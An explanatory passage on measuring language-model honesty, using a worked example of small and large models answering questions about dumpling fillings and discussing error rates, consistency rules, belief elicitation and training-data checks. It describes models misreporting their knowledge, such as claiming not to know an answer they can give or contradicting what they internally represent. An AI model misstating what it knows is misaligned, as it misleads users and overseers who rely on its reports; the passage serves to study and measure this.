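
| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently right | 40 (declines 4) | 100 (declines 10) |
| Consistently wrong | 30 (asserts all) | 30 (asserts all) |
| No consistent answer | 90 (guesses wrongly on 45, declines 45) | 30 (guesses wrongly on 15, declines 15) |
| Error rate | 75 / 160 = 47% | 45 / 160 = 28% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 75 / 124 = 60% | 45 / 70 = 64% |

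The large model has a much lower error rate and a slightly higher conditional rate. Neither difference reflects honesty, because both models guess on half of the dishes for which they have no consistent answer and decline to answer on a tenth of those they know. The large model's conditional rate is higher because false beliefs make up more of its misses.

Answering "I don't know" should also count as a misreport if the model gives the right answer whenever someone asks it to guess. A reply such as "I can't advise on foraged plants" should not count, because it makes no claim about what the model knows.

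The two kinds of misreport need separate rates. Both models have the same two rates, 50% and 10%, but pooling the misreports would give the small model a rate of 38% (49 of 130 dishes) and the large one 19% (25 of 130), only because the large model has learned about more dishes. Averaging the two rates gives 30% for both models.

Even then, the two models' unknown dishes may not be equally hard to recognise, so a stricter comparison would use only dishes for which neither model has a consistent answer. The test includes at most 30 of those. A rate of 50% measured on 30 dishes has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the test would need many more rare dishes.

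Another option is to compare models that happen to have the same accuracy, as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B nearly did in *KGHaluBench*. Giving each model its own selection of questions would also equalise accuracy, but it might make the comparison unfair. In a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers raised this concern when a reader suggested scoring only the honest and lying replies, which would drop different examples for each model. They added that the results were similar either way.

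### When a small model's answers keep changing

Measuring honesty requires finding out what a model believes, which is hardest for small models. Ren and colleagues found that answers passed their consistency checks less often as models got smaller. If a model answers "nettles" to one wording and "spinach" to another, MASK's rule records no belief, while a more lenient rule would count the majority answer as the model's belief. With small models, the choice of rule could change how a large share of the dishes are classified.

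Consistency doesn't prove belief either. A model might answer "spinach" every time because spinach is a common filling and it has no better information. Asking about invented dumplings from the same region would help detect this. If the model says they contain spinach too, its answer about the real dumpling is probably a default.

Multiple-choice probabilities can mislead in the opposite direction. A model that answers "spinach" to an open question but gives a higher probability to "nettles" in a list may simply have failed to recall the filling until the word appeared. Its answers would still look like those of the models in *Knowingly Wrong* that contradicted what they still represented. A tester who downloads a finished model usually can't compare it with its state before training, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues could.

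For a few models, a tester can check the training text as well as the answers. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) argue in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* that tests of honesty should take account of what a model saw in pretraining, and they base theirs on Pythia, an open model with public training data. If the valley's dumpling appears nowhere in that text, a confident answer about its filling must be a guess or an inference from similar dishes. Even if it does appear, the model may not have retained it. Developers of most popular small models don't publish their training data, so a tester has to rely on the answers. It is then best to sort the dishes under both the strict and the lenient rule, and to call one model more candid only if it does better under both.
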